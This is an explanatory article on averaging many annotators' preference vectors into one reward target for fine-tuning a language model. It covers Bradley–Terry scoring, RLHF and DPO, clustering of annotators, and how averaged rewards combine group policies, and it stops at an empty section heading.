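# Averaging many people's preferences into one target for fine-tuning a language model

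## What does it mean to train one model on many people's preferences?

Companies that offer a language model to the public usually give everyone the same one. They shape its behaviour by fine-tuning, which means further training a model that already writes fluently. Some of the training data comes from annotators, people who read two of the model's responses to a prompt and choose the better one. Annotators often disagree, but a single model needs a single training target, so their disagreements have to be resolved somewhere in the training.

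One way to settle disagreements among annotators is to average their preferences. Developers can describe each annotator by a preference vector, a list of numbers recording how strongly the annotator values or dislikes each feature of a response. They then average the vectors within groups of annotators, take a weighted average of the group results, and train the shared model toward the outcome. No single paper proposes this whole procedure. Its parts come from reward modelling, clustering (sorting data points into groups), social choice theory (the mathematics of collective decisions) and model merging (averaging the parameters of separately trained models).

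### A disagreement about length

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines disagreements in MultiPref, a collection of about 10,000 response pairs, each judged by four annotators. In one pair, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response works through a numbered list of factors in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal taste. Annotators disagreed over which was better. Leaving aside pairs where no annotator had more than a slight preference, annotators favoured opposite responses in 39% of MultiPref and in 24% of HelpSteer2, a similar collection of 12,000 pairs. When the researchers read samples of these disagreements, they found that the amount of detail was the most common cause, playing a part in 38% of the sample from MultiPref and 44% of the sample from HelpSteer2. Errors in a response, such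 as invented facts, played a part in 14% and 24% respectively. These shares are rough, because three of the researchers sorted the same examples and agreed only moderately, but they fit the paper's conclusion that most disagreements come from people's tastes rather than annotators' mistakes.

Some disagreement, though, arises because people judge inconsistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They picked the same side 73.9% of the time when they had first called a response much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter on combining preferences, lists fatigue, mood and previously seen examples among the reasons one person's labels vary. So when one annotator picks the long necklace answer and another picks the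 short one, that single pair of choices cannot show whether their tastes differ. Heterogeneity means the part of the disagreement that lasts, and detecting it requires repeated comparisons from the same people.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Most feedback of this kind consists of pairwise comparisons. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The annotator sees two responses side by side and rates them on a scale, often with five points running from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Training commonly uses only the winner, not the strength of the preference. Annotators can also rank several responses at once. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a team of about 40 contractors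 rank between four and nine responses at a time for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which is closely related to chess ratings, turns such choices into scores. Write x for a prompt together with one response to it, and r(x) for the score of that response. The model assumes that the chance of preferring x₁ to x₂ depends only on the gap between their scores:

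P(x₁ preferred to x₂) = σ(r(x₁) − r(x₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these chances, so only the differences between scores matter. The fitted scores are the ones that make the recorded choices most probable.

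On its own this scores only responses that somebody has compared, but a reward model can also score new ones. Engineers usually build one by taking a language model and adding a small linear layer that turns the final hidden state (the list of numbers the model computes from the prompt and response) into one score. For each comparison, training lowers the loss −log σ(r(x_w) − r(x_l)), where x_w is the response the annotator chose and x_l is the other one. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most influence on its parameters. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested matched 72.4% of the choices of annotators whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of other annotators. These rates are better than they sound, because the annotators agreed with one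 another only 72.6% of the time.

### Two ways of training the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. The shared model now counts as a policy, π: for each prompt, a probability distribution over possible responses. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

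(average of r(x) over the policy's responses) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model π₀, and λ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. (Many authors write β for this weight, but others use β for preference vectors.) *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to text, already used the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of responses in its training data, and because without it the policy can collapse onto single high-scoring answers. RLHF is now one of several training stages, which Lambert lists alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. He credits RLHF mainly with style and with subtle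 preferences that are hard to quantify. A preference for short or long answers is one example.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. It starts from a known result. The policy that best solves the penalised problem gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(x) · e^(r(x)/λ), which is its starting probability scaled up or down according to its score. (Here π(x) is the probability of the response in x, given its prompt.) Solve this for r, and the score becomes λ log(π(x)/π₀(x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two responses to one prompt, so the extra term drops out. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but probabilities from the policy and the starting model:

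−log σ( λ log[π(x_w)/π₀(x_w)] − λ log[π(x_l)/π₀(x_l)] )

Training can therefore use the comparisons directly, raising the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. The reward is still implicit in how much the policy's probabilities have changed from those of the starting model.

### Preference vectors

Both methods, in their usual form, give a response one score that holds for everybody. To let annotators differ, give each of them a score of their own and build it from shared parts. A feature map φ turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers. A linear reward multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

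r(x) = β·φ(x) = β₁φ₁(x) + β₂φ₂(x) + …

The list of weights β is the annotator's preference vector. Only β changes from person to person, while φ is the same for everyone. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses this form, with one vector for each type of person.

Take two yes-or-no features for the necklace question: whether the response is detailed, and whether it uses a numbered list. The long answer has φ = (1, 1) and the short one φ = (0, 0), so the short one scores 0 with everybody. Three invented annotators might look like this:

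| Annotator | β (detail, list) | Score of the long answer | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (2, −1) | 1 | 73% |
| Ben | (−2, −1) | −3 | 5% |
| Carla | (4, −2) | 2 | 88% |

The sign of a weight shows whether the annotator likes or dislikes the feature. Ana likes detail and dislikes lists, while Ben dislikes both. The relative sizes of the weights show how much of one feature an annotator will give up for another. Ana likes detail more than she dislikes lists, so she usually chooses the long answer, though the same detail in plain paragraphs would score 2 with her instead of 1. Carla's vector points in the same direction as Ana's and is twice as long, so they rank all possible responses in the same order, but Carla chooses more consistently. She may care more, or she may only read more carefully before she clicks, and comparisons alone can't distinguish these explanations.

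Real feature maps are much harder to interpret than this. A common choice for φ is the last hidden layer of a language model, which holds many unnamed numbers. In that case β is the same kind of object as the linear layer on top of an ordinary reward model. *From Weights to Words* (2026) works with a frozen language encoder and uses a language model to describe each preference dimension by its two opposite poles. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, point out that linearity is not a restriction if the feature map can be anything. It becomes a restriction once φ is fixed, because an annotator may care about a quality that φ does not record, and then no choice of β will capture it.

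### The procedure in four steps

With these definitions the averaging procedure is short.

1. Estimate a preference vector βᵢ for each annotator i from that person's comparisons.
2. Sort the annotators into groups, by the likeness of their vectors or by an outside attribute such as country, and average the vectors in each group g to get its centroid c_g.
3. Choose group weights w_g that sum to one, and compute the averaged target β̄ = Σ w_g c_g.
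4. Fine-tune the shared model toward β̄, for instance by using β̄·φ(x) as the reward in RLHF.

If Ana and Carla form one group and Ben another, the centroids are (3, −1.5) and (−2, −1), and weighting the groups equally gives β̄ = (0.5, −1.25). Training on this target would push the shared model mildly toward detail and firmly away from lists. A detailed answer in plain paragraphs scores 0.5, and a short plain one scores 0. The long necklace answer, with its list, scores −0.75, below the short one, although two of the three annotators lean toward the long one. Weighting the groups by size instead, two thirds and one third, changes β̄ to (1.33, −1.33), and the two necklace answers tie.

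Published work uses versions of these steps in other combinations. Aouad and colleagues aim to recover the average vector of a whole population, on the ground that it represents the average of people's utilities, and they use no groups. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes each annotator by a short list of weights over a few shared reward functions, which is the estimation step in another notation. Her system then has a jury of the individual reward models vote on candidate responses, whereas the averaging procedure would merge the models. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a weighted sum over groups, but it combines the frequencies of the groups' answers rather than their preference vectors, and they warn against applying it naively to groups that overlap. Freedman also gives the best argument for making the rule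 explicit, which is that people can then audit, debate and adjust it. This applies to the weights w_g, because somebody has to write them down.

Developers ordinarily pool all the comparisons, ignore who made which, and fit one reward model, without explicitly choosing how to combine people's preferences. Where annotators conflict, giving each response a single score settles the conflict one way or another. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that reward modelling becomes preference aggregation whether or not anyone intended it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point about DPO, which removes the separate reward model but supplies no theory of whose preferences count. The choice of annotators is also part of the aggregation. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned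 the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves. Handing the comparisons to an AI judge that works from written principles doesn't avoid the problem, because, as Halpern and colleagues note, the list of principles is itself a product of aggregation.

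## How do individual judgements become vectors, groups and centroids?

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes an early attempt to average people's preference vectors, in this case about self-driving cars. The data were 18 million choices by 1.3 million visitors to Moral Machine, a website that describes a car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups of characters it should spare. The researchers described each outcome by 23 features, such as the number of characters, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and how many were athletes, doctors or dogs. They fitted one preference vector to each visitor's choices and took the plain mean of all 1.3 million vectors, which is equivalent to putting everybody in a single group in the four-step procedure.

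The fitting method was maximum likelihood, which means choosing the vector that makes a person's recorded choices most probable. For comparison j, write dⱼ = φ(chosen response) − φ(rejected response). Under the Bradley–Terry model, person i's vector is the β that maximises

Σⱼ log σ(β·dⱼ)

where the sum runs over that person's comparisons. (Noothigattu and colleagues used the cumulative normal curve in place of σ, which has a similar shape.) This function has no false peaks, so a computer can climb to the top quickly, even for a million people.

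They averaged the vectors for speed, since the software in a car about to crash has no time to evaluate a million separate models. Averaging is also justified because scores are linear in β, so any outcome's score under the mean vector equals the mean of its scores under the individual vectors.

To see how much the averaging lost, the researchers compared the mean vector's choices with those of a simulated election. They drew rankings from the individual models and applied the Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in each ranking. The two methods picked the same winner 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten. This test assumes the individual vectors are accurate, but they were unreliable because visitors had made only about 14 comparisons each, fewer than the number of features. In a simulation with 20 voters and only 10 features, vectors fitted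 from 30 comparisons per person led to the right collective choice among five options 84.3% of the time. With 20 features, the figure fell to 74.6%.

### Getting a vector from few comparisons

Fitting a separate vector for each person usually fails for anyone who has made fewer comparisons than there are features. Some vector will correctly predict all of the person's choices, and doubling its length makes those choices even more probable, so no finite vector fits best. The standard fix is a penalty that grows with the length of β, which keeps the vector finite but pulls it toward zero, most strongly for people who have made few comparisons. This unintentionally gives those people less influence on any average.

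The problem is worse for language models, whose hidden layers often supply thousands of features. Most methods therefore learn some structure from everyone's comparisons together and leave only a few numbers to estimate for each person. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) compress the d original features into k new ones, with k much smaller than d, and give each person a vector of length k. They estimate the compression and all the personal vectors at once, by maximum likelihood. If the compression is linear, the number of unknowns for N people falls from Nd to dk + Nk. With 1,000 annotators, 4,096 features and k = 10, it falls from about 4.1 million to about 51,000. For a new annotator, the compression stays fixed and only ten numbers need fitting. The theory behind the method assumes that the original annotators'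 vectors spread across all k dimensions. If hardly any of those annotators cared about some quality, their choices provide little information for learning it.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, build each person's reward as a mixture of a few basis reward functions, which everyone shares. In the simplest version the basis functions are R(x) = Aφ(x), where A is a matrix with one row per function, and person i's reward is

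rᵢ(x) = wᵢ·R(x), with the entries of wᵢ non-negative and summing to one

The mixture weights wᵢ still give a preference vector in the earlier sense, βᵢ = Aᵀwᵢ, because wᵢ·Aφ(x) = (Aᵀwᵢ)·φ(x). Averaging people's mixture weights therefore also averages their preference vectors. Since the weights cannot be negative, a function that rewards detail cannot represent someone's dislike of it, and the basis has to include another function that penalises detail.

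Bose and colleagues tested the method on PRISM, a collection of conversations with language models in which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave feedback. With fewer than four examples per person, LoRe predicted 71.0% of new people's choices, compared with 61.0% for a single reward model shared by all. The advantage was smaller on a set of summaries of Reddit posts (66.7% compared with 64.3%), even though each new annotator supplied 50 examples. How far such gains reflect lasting personal tastes depends on the data as much as the method.

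A linear reward implies that if some detail is good, more is always better. The ideal point model drops this assumption. It gives each person a favourite location in the space of responses, and a response scores lower the further it lies from that location. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, use the score

rᵢ(x) = −‖f(x) − f(aᵢ)‖²

where f is a learned mapping and aᵢ is the person's ideal point. To save data, they build every ideal point as a weighted average of K prototypes, which all users share, so a new person needs only K weights. They prove, for a linear f and enough people in the training data, that the number of comparisons needed per person grows with K and not with the much larger number of features. The price is that nobody's ideal point can lie outside the region between the prototypes, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method will fail for new users who belong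 there.

Ideal points can also be averaged. If f is linear, the mean ideal point ranks responses exactly as people's mean score does, because expanding the square leaves aᵢ only in a linear term and in a constant that is the same for every response. This equivalence no longer holds when f is a neural network, as it is in Chen and colleagues' main experiments. They suggest that a system could start a new user at the mean of all known users' ideal points and adjust that point as comparisons come in.

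The method that needs the least computation involves no fitting. It subtracts the mean feature vector of the responses a person rejected from the mean feature vector of the responses they chose. This difference points in the same direction as the first step of a maximum likelihood fit that starts from β = 0, because every comparison has equal weight at that point. Later steps of a fit would correct for features that occur together, but the mean difference does not. If the detailed responses in the data also tend to be blunt, a person who likes detail will seem to like bluntness.

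Two studies give this shortcut some support. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that the internal activations of chosen and rejected responses mostly overlap, but their means clearly differ. The gap is smaller in a dataset with noisier labels and disappears when the researchers shuffle the labels. However, these means cover whole datasets, and a single person's mean rests on far fewer responses. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) studies individuals through the explanations that annotators wrote for their labels. A classifier identified the annotator 57.3% of the time from one explanation and 96.4% of the time from the average of 50 by the same person. Averaging cancels out the subject matter of each item and leaves the writer's habits. A click on one of two responses reveals much less about a person than a written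 explanation, so preferences probably need to be averaged over more examples.

### Sorting people into groups

The most direct way to form groups is to ask people their country, age or religion and group them by their answers. A developer can then place a new person without collecting any comparisons from them, and everyone can see which group they are in. Bose and colleagues object that such categories hide differences between their members and poorly suit people whose preferences don't follow the categories.

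*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators without using vectors, based on how often they gave the same label to the same item. In its example, eleven people who labelled the sentiment of texts in Nigerian Pidgin fall into groups of three, three and five. This method requires annotators to judge the same items, so it would not work on PRISM, where participants held their own conversations.

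With preference vectors in hand, the usual choice is k-means, which looks for K groups whose members lie close together:

1. Pick K starting centroids, for instance the vectors of K random annotators.
2. Assign each annotator to the nearest centroid.
3. Replace each centroid with the mean of the vectors assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no one changes group.

Neither step can increase the total squared distance between annotators and their centroids, so the algorithm always stops, but it may stop at a poor solution. For example, suppose we want to divide ten people into two groups using two features, detail and bluntness. Six people (A) have the vector (2, 1), meaning they like detail more than bluntness but like both. Three people (B) have (−2, 1), and one person (C) has (0, −3). If the starting centroids are the vectors of A and C, the B people join A because they are slightly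 nearer to it than to C. The algorithm then stops with a total squared distance of 32. The best solution puts B and C together, with a total of 15. The usual remedy is to run k-means from many starting points and keep the best result.

Distances also depend on units. If one feature runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 500, the second will determine the groups, so researchers commonly rescale the features before measuring distances.

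### Estimating groups and rewards together

Because k-means sees only the fitted vectors, it treats one based on three comparisons as no less reliable than one based on three hundred. Expectation–maximization (EM) works from the comparisons themselves and lets people belong to groups by degrees. It starts with a rough guess at each group's vector and at ηg, the share of people in group g. Then it alternates two steps:

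1. **Expectation.** For each annotator i and group g, compute the probability of membership, γᵢg = ηg·Pg(i's choices) / Σₕ ηₕ·Pₕ(i's choices), where Pg is the probability of those choices under group g's vector.
2. **Maximization.** Set ηg to the average of γᵢg over all annotators, and refit each group's vector by maximum likelihood, counting annotator i's comparisons with weight γᵢg.

Suppose two groups are equally large. Members of the first choose a long answer over a short one 73% of the time, and members of the second do so 27% of the time. Someone who picks the long answer in a single comparison has a 73% probability of belonging to the first group. If they pick it in three comparisons out of three, the probability is 95%. People with few comparisons stay split between the groups and influence both.

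Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use EM to train a separate language model for each group, with a weighted form of DPO in the second step. They also show that if each person compares only one pair of responses, no algorithm can recover the types in the population, however many people take part. For example, if half the people have the vector β and the other half have −β, the two halves' chances of choosing the first response in any pair add up to one. The population as a whole therefore splits 50–50 on every question, just as it would if everyone were indifferent.

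They propose offering three responses instead of two. If the responses score 1, 0 and −1 with half the population and −1, 0 and 1 with the other half, both halves choose the second response 24% of the time, whereas indifferent people would choose it 33% of the time. A second comparison from each person would also help in this example, because people with real preferences answer more consistently than indifferent people.

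Park and colleagues use a stricter version, in which each person belongs entirely to the group whose reward model best explains their choices. This can go wrong when a group temporarily has only a few members, since its reward model will fit their quirks. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise called PREC, which also assigns each user to one group but gives everyone outside the group a small weight when refitting that group's reward model. The features come from a network pretrained on robot movements alone, without preference labels.

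Kim and colleagues compared PREC with k-means on simulated robots and 30 scripted users, each of whom labelled 50 movements as good or bad. They evaluated the groups with the silhouette score, which is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is a user's average distance to members of their own group and b is their average distance to the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean tighter, better separated groups. Because the researchers had written the users' preferences, they could calculate the score from the true preference vectors.

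| Method | 2 groups | 3 groups | 5 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means on mean differences | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| k-means on fitted vectors | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

The method hardly matters with two groups, but with five, PREC does far better than k-means, even though the k-means versions in the table had access to the features that determined the users' preferences and PREC did not. Kim and colleagues attribute this to k-means inheriting the errors in the individual vectors, while PREC pools the labels of similar users as it forms the groups. In the table, the mean difference also did nearly as well as a proper fit, and it takes less computation. These results all come from scripted users who follow a fixed formula, and Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

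Methods that estimate groups and rewards together don't strictly produce centroids. EM fits each group's vector to pooled comparisons, and that vector may not equal the mean of the members' own vectors. PREC's group rewards are small neural networks, so a developer who wants one target would have to average the networks' scores.

### How many groups?

Grouping people trades one kind of error for another. Suppose each fitted vector equals the person's true vector bᵢ plus independent random error with total variance s². Let c be the mean of the true vectors in a group of n people. If we use the group's centroid to stand for person i, the expected squared error is

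‖bᵢ − c‖² + s²/n

Suppose each person's fitted vector has an expected squared error of s², and the fitting errors are independent and average to zero. If we use the centroid of a group of n people to describe one member, the expected squared error is d² + s²/n, where d is the distance between the member's true vector and c, the mean of the group's true vectors. The first term is bias, the error from treating unlike people as alike, and the second is variance, the error from having little data. Larger groups reduce the variance and usually increase the bias. In a group of ten, the centroid describes a member better on average than their own fitted vector does as long as d² is below 0.9s².

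Park and colleagues prove a bound with the same two parts for a system that trains one model per group. As the number of groups rises, the variance term grows and the bias term shrinks. They also tested the idea on the Reddit summaries, using 5,373 comparisons from each of the five most active annotators, which is more data than all but a few annotators supply. For the larger of two language models, separate reward models for each person, or for each of two groups, predicted choices better than a single shared reward model.

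The bias within groups can be considerable. *CARD* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups users by their past writing, trains a small add-on to a language model for each group, and then fits a personal vector for each user. On a headline-writing task, removing the group add-on lowered the overlap between the system's words and the user's own from 0.218 to 0.207. Removing the personal vector instead lowered it to 0.148, so most of what the system learned about a user's style was particular to that user.

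The data alone do not determine how many groups to use. Minimizing total squared distance cannot settle the number, because the lowest achievable total never rises as groups are added. For the ten invented people, it is 46.8 with one group, 15 with two and 0 with three. Chen and colleagues choose the number of prototypes, K, by cross-validation. They fit the model with several values of K and keep the one that best predicts comparisons left out of the fitting. Another common approach is to choose the K with the highest silhouette score.

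*Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) shows how much judgement is left to the researcher. The paper ran k-means on people who had labelled texts as sexist or not, trying every K from 2 to 20. For English, the silhouette score favoured three groups. For Spanish, it favoured two groups (0.465, against 0.349 for three), but the paper used three. With two groups, people who had called 7% of texts sexist were grouped with people who had called 89% sexist. The silhouette score didn't reflect this difference because it measured distance over several features, and most of the variation was in features other than this rate, such as how often a person agreed with the rest. Adding a third group cut the average gap between a person's rate and their group's rate from 0.099 to 0.059.

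Kim and colleagues let the company that deploys the robots set the number of groups, because each group gets its own control policy and regulators may require each policy to be checked separately. The averaging procedure, by contrast, produces a single model however many groups there are, so extra groups add little work. The final average also further reduces random errors in the centroids, but not systematic ones, such as the pull toward zero from a length penalty.

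### From centroids to the averaged target

Once the groups are settled, the rest is arithmetic. For a group g with n_g members, the centroid is

c_g = (1/n_g) Σ βᵢ, summed over the members of g

If people belong to groups by degrees, it becomes a weighted mean, Σ γᵢg βᵢ / Σ γᵢg, summed over all annotators.

The averaged target is β̄ = Σ w_g c_g, as before. For the ten invented people, weighting the groups by size gives

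β̄ = 0.6·(2, 1) + 0.3·(−2, 1) + 0.1·(0, −3) = (0.6, 0.6)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is a convenient measure for comparing this target with each group. It equals the vectors' dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

| Group | People | Centroid (detail, bluntness) | Cosine with the target | Score of a detailed, blunt response |
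|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | (2, 1) | 0.95 | 3 |
| B | 3 | (−2, 1) | −0.32 | −1 |
| C | 1 | (0, −3) | −0.71 | −3 |

The target points in nearly the same direction as A and away from both B and C. Of the four kinds of response these two features allow, the detailed, blunt one scores highest, at 1.2, and is also A's favourite. Everyone in B and C would rather have a short, tactful response, which scores 0.

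When the weights match the groups' sizes, the grouping has no effect on the target. Each w_g is then n_g/N, where N is the total number of people, so the n_g cancels and β̄ is the mean of everybody's vectors. The best k-means solution with two groups merges B and C, giving them a joint centroid of (−1.5, 0) and a weight of 0.4, and the target is still (0.6, 0.6). Noothigattu and colleagues took the plain mean over 1.3 million voters, and they would have got the same result if they had first sorted the voters into any groups and weighted each group by its size. Under other weights the grouping does matter. If every group counts equally, the target is (0, −0.33) with three groups and (0.25, 0.5) with two, so the number of groups determines whether training discourages or encourages bluntness.

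## How does an averaged preference vector change the shared model?

Developers can apply the group weights at several points between the annotators' comparisons and the shared model's answers. The four-step procedure averages preference vectors, and therefore rewards, before fine-tuning. Developers could also train a separate model for each group and then average the models' output probabilities or parameters. Or they could add an averaged vector to the model's activations while it writes, without changing its parameters. These methods can produce quite different behaviour even with the same groups and weights.

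### The best policy for an averaged reward

Because scores are linear in the preference vector, the averaged target gives each response the reward r̄(x) = Σ w_g r_g(x), where r_g(x) = c_g·φ(x) is group g's reward. RLHF then maximises the policy's average reward minus the drift penalty, λ · KL(π ‖ π₀). The derivation of DPO took the solution to this kind of problem as known, but the proof is short. For one prompt and any reward r, define the policy

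π\*(x) = π₀(x) · e^(r(x)/λ) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(x) · e^(r(x)/λ) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(x) = λ log(π\*(x)/π₀(x)) + λ log Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the quantity to maximise into

λ log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π\*)

Z doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\*.

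Now put the averaged reward in place of r. Because the group weights sum to one,

π₀(x) · e^(r̄(x)/λ) = ∏ [π₀(x) · e^(r_g(x)/λ)]^(w_g)

and each expression in square brackets is proportional to π_g(x), the best policy for group g alone. The best policy for the averaged reward is therefore

π̄(x) ∝ ∏ π_g(x)^(w_g)

This is a weighted geometric mean of the groups' own policies, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) proves this result and uses it to combine already trained models. The result assumes that every model starts from the same π₀, uses the same λ and reaches its optimum, though real training only approximates that optimum.

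### Compromises and random mixtures

An alternative is a mixture, the weighted arithmetic mean of the groups' probabilities, Σ w_g π_g(x). Sampling from it is the same as picking a group at random, with probability w_g, and answering as that group's model would.

Suppose the starting model assigns equal probability to three possible responses, λ is 1, and two groups have equal weight. The first group gives the responses rewards of 3, 0 and 2, and the second gives them 0, 3 and 2. Each group has its own favourite, and the third response is a compromise that both like fairly well.

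| Policy | First group's favourite | Second group's favourite | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the first group | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Best for the second group | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Averaged rewards | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Mixture | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

Averaging the rewards makes the compromise the most likely response, because its average reward is 2 and each favourite's is 1.5. The mixture gives the compromise no more probability than either group's own policy does. But averaging rewards doesn't always favour compromises. If the compromise is worth only 0.5 to each group, its probability falls to 0.16 under averaged rewards and 0.07 in the mixture, and the shared model usually gives one of the groups' favourites.

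A weaker drift penalty widens the gap between the two rules. With the original rewards and λ = 0.5, the compromise gets a probability of 0.58 under averaged rewards and 0.12 in the mixture. As λ approaches zero, a model trained on averaged rewards always offers the compromise, while the mixture never does and instead offers each favourite half the time.

*Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the mixture to a logical "or" and the geometric mean to a logical "and". A response is fairly likely in the mixture if any one group's model often gives it, whereas the geometric mean requires every model to give it some probability. For example, suppose the second group's reward for the first group's favourite drops from 0 to −10. That response still has a probability of 0.35 in the mixture, but its probability under averaged rewards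 falls from 0.27 to 0.003. Averaging rewards therefore lets a group with only half the weight nearly veto a response it strongly objects to.

The two rules also minimise different distances. The geometric mean is the policy π that minimises Σ w_g KL(π ‖ π_g), and the mixture minimises Σ w_g KL(π_g ‖ π). Ordinary training on example answers minimises the second sum when the examples come from the groups' models in proportion to their weights. Developers who fine-tune on a combined dataset of answers that suit each group are therefore aiming at the mixture, while those who use RLHF on the averaged target are aiming at the geometric mean. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves both minimisation results, and also proves that splitting a group into identical copies that share its weight changes neither the geometric mean nor the mixture.

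Razafindralambo and colleagues prove that, under both rules, when the members have equal weight, the combined model gives every response a log-probability at least as high as the average of the members' log-probabilities. They call this a "wisdom of crowds" effect, which makes sense for models that are all estimating the same fact. Groups with different tastes have no common answer, so for them the guarantee only limits how unlikely a response can become.

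### Who gains when the average reward rises

Raising the average reward can leave some groups worse off. If a training step multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(εr̄(x)), with ε close to zero, and rescales, the average reward of group g changes by about ε times the covariance between r_g and r̄ over the model's responses. If responses that score well on the averaged target tend to score badly with the group, the covariance is negative and the group's average reward falls.

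In the earlier example of ten people, groups A, B and C have the centroids (2, 1), (−2, 1) and (0, −3) for detail and bluntness, and weighting them by size gives the target (0.6, 0.6). If the starting model produces all four combinations of the two features equally often, the covariances are 0.45 for A, −0.15 for B and −0.45 for C. The first training steps therefore help the six people in A and hurt the other four. Here each covariance is a quarter of the dot product of the group's centroid and the target, so it has the same sign as their cosine.

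*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) derives a covariance rule of this kind for language models trained on several rewards at once. Lu and Jiang found that improvement on some objectives at the expense of others was common across training algorithms but depended strongly on the model. Their remedy raises an objective's weight during training whenever its covariance falls too low. If each objective were a group's preferences, this would protect a losing group, but the final model would no longer follow the weights that developers originally set.

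### Combining models while they write

Developers can combine the groups' models during text generation instead of training on the average, because averaged rewards lead to a geometric mean of policies. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a number called a logit for every possible next token. Averaging the models' logits gives the rescaled geometric mean of their next-token probabilities. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, used this method with models trained separately to be helpful, harmless and humorous. With equal weights on the three qualities, the total reward was 12.8% higher than when they averaged the models' parameters. A model retrained on the combined reward still balanced harmlessness and humour better.

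Combining models token by token is only an approximation, because the derivation above concerns whole responses. Suppose two groups' models both begin with either "Gold" or "Silver", each half the time. After "Silver" they continue identically. After "Gold" there are two possible continuations, and each model picks a different one 99% of the time. The geometric mean over whole responses starts with "Gold" only 17% of the time, because the models disagree about what should follow. Averaging logits step by step still starts with "Gold" half the time, because the first-step logits don't reflect the later disagreement. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may give worse results.

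Wang and colleagues tested their version, Mixing Preference Optimization (MPO), on the same three qualities. They started from Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model, and trained one copy for each quality with DPO. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then judged the answers against those of the starting model. These are the shares of decided comparisons that each model won under the stronger of two drift penalties:

| Model | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous |
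|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for helpfulness | 56.1% | 47.6% | 48.8% |
| Trained for harmlessness | 45.7% | 54.3% | 37.2% |
| Trained for humour | 41.8% | 44.6% | 62.2% |
| Average of the three models' parameters | 51.9% | 53.7% | 50.0% |
| MPO | 54.9% | 53.1% | 57.1% |

MPO was the only model in the table to beat the starting model on all three qualities. With the weaker penalty, both MPO and the parameter average lost to the starting model on helpfulness, winning 46.3% and 44.8% of comparisons. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of averaging probabilities, because MPO set its weights to improve the worst-served quality, while the parameter average used equal weights. With the weaker penalty, MPO gave the humour model almost no weight, since the harmlessness model already scored well on humour.

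Combining outputs also requires running every group's model whenever anyone asks a question. Wang and colleagues list the extra memory among the method's limitations. A company with many groups and millions of users would have a strong reason to prefer one ordinary model.

### Averaging parameters

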